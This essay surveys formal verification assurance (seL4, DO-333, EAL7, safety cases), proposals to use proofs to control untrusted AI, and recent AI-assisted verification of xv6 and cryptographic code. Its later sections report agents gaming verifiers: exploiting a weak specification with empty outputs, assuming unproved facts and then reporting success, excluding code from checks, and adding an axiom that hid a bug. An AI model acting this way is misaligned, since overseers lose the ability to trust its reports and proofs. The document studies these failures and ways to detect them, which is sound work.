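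The proof settles the first row, but the whole claim fails if any other row is false.

Tests can support a proof only if they don't share its weaknesses. Rushby describes an analysis by Littlewood and Wright of a case that combines tests with a proof. In Rushby's illustrative numbers, the specification has a 1% chance of being wrong. The testers derive their expected results from the same specification, so if it is wrong, those results have a 98% chance of being wrong too. The chance that both are wrong is 0.98%, and the tests would then do little to reveal the mistake. If the testers instead used a separate source that was wrong 5% of the time, the chance that both are wrong would fall to 0.05%.

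### What certifiers ask for

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. Its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets companies use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The company has to use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify its claim that its method never accepts a false property, and explain its assumptions. If the proof is about source code, the company must also show that the property still holds in the compiled code. It must still run some tests on the real computer.

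The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven assurance levels. The highest, EAL7, requires a formal model of the security policy, formal descriptions of what the product does and of its high-level design, and a proof that the two descriptions agree. Evaluators also test the product and look for ways to attack it. EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the code itself, so seL4's code-level proofs go further. Klein and colleagues write that even their proof about a model of seL4's initialiser is more than EAL7 would require.

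A high assurance level can still be misleading. The manufacturer usually writes the document that defines which functions, threats and assumptions the evaluation covers, so an EAL7 certificate may apply only to a narrow claim.

Aviation's software assurance levels are hard to connect to failure rates. DO-178B, the previous version of the aircraft software standard, had 66 objectives for its highest level and 65 for the next. Rushby associates these two levels with failure rates of about 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million per hour, and asks how the one extra objective, a testing requirement, could make software a hundred times more reliable.

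### How such arguments mislead

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases because people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

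Evidence can also seem to support more than it does. In Rushby's example, learning that a playing card is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the chance that the card is red is still 1 in 2. Similarly, a test result that makes full correctness more likely doesn't necessarily make every consequence of correctness more likely.

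Leveson and the sociologist Charles Perrow raise a broader objection, arguing that major accidents often come from interactions between parts that each behave as designed. On this view, proving one part correct does little for safety. Rushby agrees that interactions matter but replies that they dominate accidents only because parts have become so reliable. Even proofs of weak properties can expose poor work elsewhere. Automatic analysis has found bugs in aircraft software that had passed the tests for the highest level, which suggests that those tests missed other problems too.

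### What a statement of scope should contain

Assessors need to know exactly what the proof covers, whichever method they choose. The table shows what a short statement of that coverage might contain for seL4 on one type of processor.

| Item | Example for seL4 on ARMv7 |
|---|---|
| Property | The kernel meets its specification, and programs can't change data without permission. Timing is not included. |
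| Code version | The exact source revision and a fingerprint of the compiled kernel |
| Configuration | The board, one processor core, and no floating point, virtual machines or mixed-criticality scheduling |
| Assumptions | The assembly and start-up code are correct, the hardware matches its model, and devices don't overwrite kernel memory |
| Unchecked steps | Whether the list of conditions for safe use of virtual memory is complete |
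| Trusted tools | The proof checker, and the tools that compare the compiled kernel with the C code |

The build system should generate as much of this as possible. A list generated from libcrux's build files would have revealed its skipped proofs.

The statement also needs a date, because what the proofs cover can change. In March 2026, *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) described the kernel's mixed-criticality version as unverified, but by June this was out of date for one type of processor. A configuration change can reduce coverage just as quickly. If an engineer at the car maker NIO, which has sold electric cars with seL4 since 2024, switched a verified single-core kernel to several cores, the existing proofs would no longer cover it.

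## What does this record mean for AI that delivers checked components?

Some AI safety researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems that nobody fully trusts. People would accept an AI's code or decisions only after a simple program had checked a proof that these meet a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that this works whatever the AI's intentions, because even a very intelligent system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood".

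### Accepting code from an untrusted AI

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and they want AI to do the other three steps. They also want hardware that won't run code without a proof. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety.

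*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of such designs. Each has a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that must approve the AI's output. In one example, an AI infers what a piece of old, insecure software was for, works out the specification with the people involved, and replaces the software with verified code.

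Having AI deliver proofs is appealing because a proof may be very hard to find but easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. People then don't have to understand the AI or read its proof, but they still have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model.

However, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that AI produced verified code for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny relies on a large automatic solver, while Lean has a small kernel, so AI did best where people had to trust the most code. Even a small kernel can be wrong, as the AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture showed in July 2026.

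Once installed, a component delivered by an AI has the same problems as any other verified component. An AI could deliver a correct binary search, and the program around it could still pass it an unsorted array. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching the running system for signs that the world model is wrong and then switching to a backup, which helps only if the signs appear in time.

### Does the proof describe this machine?

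Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check that the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. But in one analysis of Mars missions that Dickson cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure.

Several of Dickson's objections concern the limits of physical models. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would need a model of the human body and detailed data about its state. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson doubts that AI will make such modeling possible before it becomes superintelligent, which would be too late.

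The last objection applies even if the model is perfect. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that it can't make anything dangerous. The buyer can check every step of the proof and still not know whether the delivered machine matches the one in the proof or has hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continual physical inspections. Software users can partly address this by comparing a program's bytes with those in the theorem, but there is no equally simple test for a circuit board.

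One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. Their paper mentions machines that can't synthesise certain pathogens, and checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating a human body. The commenter is right about that example, but Dickson's objection is fair against another one in the paper, which proposes to verify that the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit.

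In the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Omohundro wrote that the aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. Another commenter agreed that a proof could show that a program resists attacks, but said it couldn't show that the program is harmless to everything else. A program might send ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone's MySQL database. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover the code of every system the program might contact.

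In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds favours verified software built by AI, but not as a replacement for other work on AI safety. Judging by existing systems, this seems about right. Dickson's objections are strongest against promises about viruses, drones and people, and much weaker against promises about software, where the main obstacles have been the effort proofs require and the quality of specifications.

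### From 20 person-years to 102 days

The proof of seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code took 20 person-years, and its developers thought they could do it again in eight. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on AI and security, estimated from limited data that the effort grows with the square of the code's size. It expected AI to speed up the work 3 to 10 times over the next few years, and advised most projects to stay well below 500,000 lines.

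The most impressive result since then comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used many Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including developing the underlying theory.

People would have needed 3.5 to 9 person-years for a kernel of that size, by the essay's formula. Two people working full-time for 102 days put in 0.56 person-years, which is 6 to 16 times less. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ. The xv6 proof covers more of the hardware than seL4's, but it doesn't show that one program's private data can't leak to another.

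The agents also needed a lot of direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions to them were about three times as long as their paper. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to discard its work and start again with a more precise goal.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes agents that wrote almost all of a 77,700-line collection of security software with proofs. For one part, the post-quantum algorithm FrodoKEM, the agents needed about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that AI proved one step of a compiler correct in about 96 hours, following a known strategy. Experts had spent several months proving a similar step, though they had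 to invent some of the method. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, spent four person-weeks in 2025 manually proving that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. It guesses that agents would now cut this to less than one person-week.

| Software | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, about 10,000 lines | 20 person-years | No figure |
| xv6, 6,657 lines | 3.5 to 9 person-years (estimate) | 2 people for 102 days |
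| FrodoKEM, without proof of correct results | About 6 weeks | About 6 hours of supervision |
| One step of a compiler | Several months (similar step) | About 96 hours |
| Monad's fee rule | 4 person-weeks | Less than 1 person-week (guess) |

All these figures come from the people who did the work, and none of the teams ran a controlled comparison. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) comes closer. It gave an AI system the opening lines of seL4's existing proofs to complete, which would have saved 71% of the human effort on average. Without any human-written lines, the system could prove only theorems that make up 36% of the proof text.

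### Does the boundary move outward?

Making proofs easier to produce could extend verification to more of a system, or it could simply lead to more verified parts with unproved code between them. xv6 is the best evidence so far that verification can cover more of a system.

The xv6 proof shows several things that seL4's proofs only assume, including that the start-up and assembly code is correct and that devices don't overwrite kernel memory. It does this for a kernel that uses several processor cores. The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proof also covers the shell and a few small programs. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors, though it may print nothing because the theorem doesn't guarantee progress.

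People still have to trust the proof checker, the statement of the theorem, and the model of the computer, including its memory and devices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested the model against an emulator, a simulated processor and a real circuit board, but tested the disk only on the emulator.

When the researchers extended the boundary, they found faults at every level: ten bugs in the kernel, one in the grep program, one in the official model of the RISC-V processor and one in a tool that translates that model into Lean. In the processor model, one core could record that it had used an entry in the table of memory addresses by writing the whole entry back. If another core had just deleted the entry, this write restored it. The researchers noticed the error because it blocked their proof. They would probably have missed an error that made the model behave better than a real processor, because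 it would have made the proof easier.

In other projects, AI has mostly produced more separate pieces. Philipp's collection includes a messaging program that runs without an ordinary operating system, but the proofs establish correct results only for certain parts, such as the hash functions, AES and X25519. For the post-quantum algorithms and the network protocols, they generally show only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflows. Category Labs proved one side of Monad's fee check, in C++, but hasn't yet verified the other side, in Rust.

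In *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, Enyedi (2026) proposes that AI assemble software from modules that people have certified, and considers full verification too expensive for most modules. The new, lower costs of verification weaken that argument, but people may still want to know where a module came from. In 2024 an attacker who had gained the trust of the maintainers of XZ, a compression tool that nearly 30,000 Linux packages depended on, hid a backdoor in it. Combining certified modules also takes work. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) proposed a similar library of verified components and warned that if security depends on several of them, someone has to reason about how they interact.

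Whether verification can extend to a system like Linux depends on how the effort grows with the size of the code. Linux has about 40 million lines, 6,000 times as many as xv6. If the effort grew in proportion, verifying Linux would take about 3,400 person-years, less than half of the 7,500 that a 2008 estimate gave for writing it. If the effort grew with the square of the size, it would take 20 million person-years. The xv6 project gives hints in both directions. Agents could prove separate functions in parallel, but changes to shared specifications were the slowest part of the work, and a larger system has more code that depends on each specification.

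### Proofs of the wrong property

AI can also produce a valid proof of something useless. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), an AI wrote a specification for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. The specification required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a function that turns every lower-case letter into Q would satisfy it. The verifier accepted the specification, as it would accept one that required nothing.

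AI may then exploit such a gap. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) asked models to write a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order, and required this for every x:

x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and appears exactly once in the result

For the input [5, 3, 5], the right answer is [3, 5]. But the empty list also passes, because no x is in it and no x appears in it exactly once, so both sides of the condition are false for every x. One model found this and returned the empty list for every input.

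Philipp's agents made a subtler mistake in SSH, a protocol for secure connections to other computers. Each session key is a hash of several values, and the agent swapped two of them:

The standard: hash(K, H, X, session ID)
The agent's code: hash(K, X, H, session ID)

Every proof passed because no specification covered the order. The error appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

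*SWE-Proof* (2026) measures how much a good specification helps agents on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real projects. Agents that wrote their own specification and verified their code against it did no better than agents working without one. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1%.

Agents also leave proof steps unchecked. Philipp's agent couldn't complete some proofs about ML-KEM, so it told the prover to assume the missing facts and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from verification. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) calls extra assumptions a common form of cheating, and describes a model that assumed the statement it was supposed to prove. Libcrux's developers also assumed some steps without proof, so this isn't unique to AI, but an agent that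 keeps trying until the verifier accepts its work will find such shortcuts more often.

Most of these shortcuts are easy to detect automatically. *TLA-Verus* (2026) rejects any proof that adds an assumption or axiom, or that changes the task. In the xv6 project, an automated job lists every axiom behind the main theorem. An agent had once added an axiom that hid a kernel bug the agent hadn't noticed.

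A weak theorem is harder to catch. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent whether everything was finished, and only then learned that their theorem about crashes was worthless, because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk each time. The agent had recorded this in a long design document that they hadn't read in full.

People checking the xv6 proof mainly need to study the main theorem and the hardware model. The theorem doesn't mention the specifications of individual functions, and if one of those is too weak, the main proof usually fails. A collection of separate components has no such main proof, so somebody has to read every specification.

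### AI also searches the unproved code

AI makes proofs easier to produce, but it also makes faults easier to find in everything that has no proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that coding agents can find ways to exploit live blockchain programs worth millions of dollars. An AI tool found the eight vulnerabilities that Rogers reported in the unverified parts of Amazon's library in 2026, and a Claude agent found the two faults around lean-zip in less than a day.

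The models are improving quickly at finding design bugs. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a bug in one of Monad's draft designs during an ordinary review and found it only while attempting a proof. In June, Opus 4.8 found the same bug by review alone, although the bug may have been in its training data.

AI review still misses a lot. Category Labs cites a way to estimate how much, borrowed from counting frogs in a pond. If one search finds n₁ bugs, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the total is roughly:

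n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one model finds 20 bugs and another finds 15, with 3 in common. The estimated total is 100 bugs, of which the models have found 32. The true number is probably higher, because both models tend to find the easy ones.

A specification can help even before anyone has a proof. One Monad bug crashed a computer on the test network because the code behaved differently from the proved model. Opus 4.8 repeatedly missed the bug when it had the code and the informal design, but found it after Category Labs supplied the formal specification and asked for a counterexample.

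AI agents make unproved code a better target because they make it easier to search for flaws. If a team verifies only its cryptography, an attacker with an agent can search the rest of the code overnight. Isolated verified components therefore protect less against such attackers than they used to, unless they also limit the damage from faults elsewhere, as a kernel does. This gives defenders a reason to extend proofs to the code around their components, starting with the code that handles untrusted input.

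### Whole systems soon, or a lasting remainder?

Omohundro expects that AI systems will soon be able to build software with safety proofs "rapidly and cheaply". This has largely come true for small, self-contained software, since two people and their agents verified a kernel and a shell in less than four months. Verifying a browser or a power station is still far off, and making proofs easier to produce won't show that a sensor is accurate or that an administrator chose the right rule.

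The optimists' case would be stronger if a team verified an existing product of 500,000 lines, at a cost roughly proportional to its size, and kept the proofs current through a few years of normal releases. xv6 is encouraging on the last point, because agents repaired its proofs within hours each time the kernel changed. Outsiders would then need to attack the product for a year and find few wrong specifications. On tests like SWE-Proof, agents' own specifications would have to help about as much as correct ones supplied by people.

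The sceptics would be right if the effort of verification grew with the square of the code's size, or if audits kept finding valid proofs that proved the wrong property. Their case would also be stronger if fully verified systems kept failing about as often as before because of hardware, sensors and the instructions people gave them. Nobody has run a large, fully verified system long enough to find out.
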